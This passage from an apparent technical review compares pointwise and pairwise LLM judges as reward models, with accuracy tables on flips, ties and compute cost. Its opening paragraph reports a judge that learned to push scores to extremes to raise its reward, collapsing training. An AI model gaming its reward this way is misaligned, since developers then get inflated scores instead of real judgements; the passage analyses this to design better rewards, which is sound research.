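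The all-or-nothing reward avoids rewarding the judge for exaggerating the gap between its scores. *IRPM* also tested rewarding the probability of the correct preference, $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$, where $s^c$ is a score for the better answer and $s^r$ one for the worse. This reward is 0.73 for a gap of 1 and 0.95 for a gap of 3, so the judge can always increase it by widening the gap. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies even small differences in reward. In this test, the scores moved towards the extremes and training collapsed.

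Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, found the same tendency, which they call score polarisation, in a judge of generated and edited images. Their Thinking Reward Model writes criteria for each image, checks the image against them and then scores it. In training, a score earns a reward only if it is on the correct side of the other image's average score by a set margin, and a larger gap earns nothing more.

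On MMRB2, a benchmark of image preferences, this training raised accuracy from 65.8% to 67.9% for generated images and from 53.0% to 58.2% for edited ones. The main figures for generated images leave out ties, which can inflate a pointwise judge's accuracy. A judge that ties on 30 of 100 pairs and gets 49 of the other 70 right would score 70%, but 64% if each tie counted as half right.

### Are ties better than flips?

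Whitehouse and colleagues report flips and ties in the same column because in both cases the judge doesn't consistently favor one answer, but the two affect rewards differently. A tie is visible immediately and gives both rollouts the same reward. If the pair is judged in only one order, a flip goes undetected and one rollout wins because of its position. Judging in both orders gives each rollout half a win when the verdict flips, while resolving a tie requires more scores.

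The next table compares the PPE Correctness results of pairwise and pointwise judges trained on the same pairs. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Judge | Right in both orders, or higher score for the better answer | Flips or ties | Remaining pairs | Accuracy if a flip or tie counts as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |
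| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 72.2% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge is better by the stricter measure in the first column. But it also prefers the wrong answer more often. If each flip or tie counts as half a correct verdict, which matches its effect on rewards when a developer judges in both orders, the two kinds of judge are almost equally accurate. On JudgeBench, by the same calculation, the pointwise judge is more accurate at 8B (61.7% against 58.4%) and the pairwise judge is more accurate at 70B (70.3% against 68.3%).

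The pointwise judge did much worse on PPE Preference, which consists of human votes between chatbot answers. With one score per answer, the 70B version chose the preferred answer only 50.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the pairwise judge in one order. Ties count as errors here, so frequent ties probably explain part of the gap. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the pointwise result to 65.1%, but scoring eight rollouts this way would take 256 calls, far more than comparing every pair in both orders.

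*IRPM* needed fewer repeats. Its 32-billion-parameter judge gave both answers the same score on 8.2% of pairs when it scored each answer once, 2.3% when it scored each twice and 0.47% when it scored each eight times. Accuracy over four benchmarks, with ties counted as half correct, was 77.2% with one score per answer, 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. A pairwise judge trained on the same data from the same starting model did better than the single-score version on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small changes in content (84.3% against 79.6%), but worse on JudgeBench (71.1% against 74.6%).

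These accuracies don't measure how errors spread through a group. If a pointwise judge scores one rollout too high, that rollout can move ahead of all seven others. A pairwise judge would have to give several wrong verdicts to have the same effect, although a single bias, such as a preference for longer responses, could cause them all.

*IRPM* also tests judges as sources of reward by training Qwen2.5-7B with each one and measuring the trained model's accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. With one score per rollout, its judge raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with RRM, a pairwise judge that needed four times as many judge calls. With four scores per rollout, which used about as much compute as the pairwise judges, accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. The pairwise judges also had different training data and methods, so the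 test doesn't isolate the effect of scoring answers separately.

The time saving is clearer. The pointwise judge took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. Training the judge took 22 hours longer, but the reinforcement learning that followed took 61 hours less.
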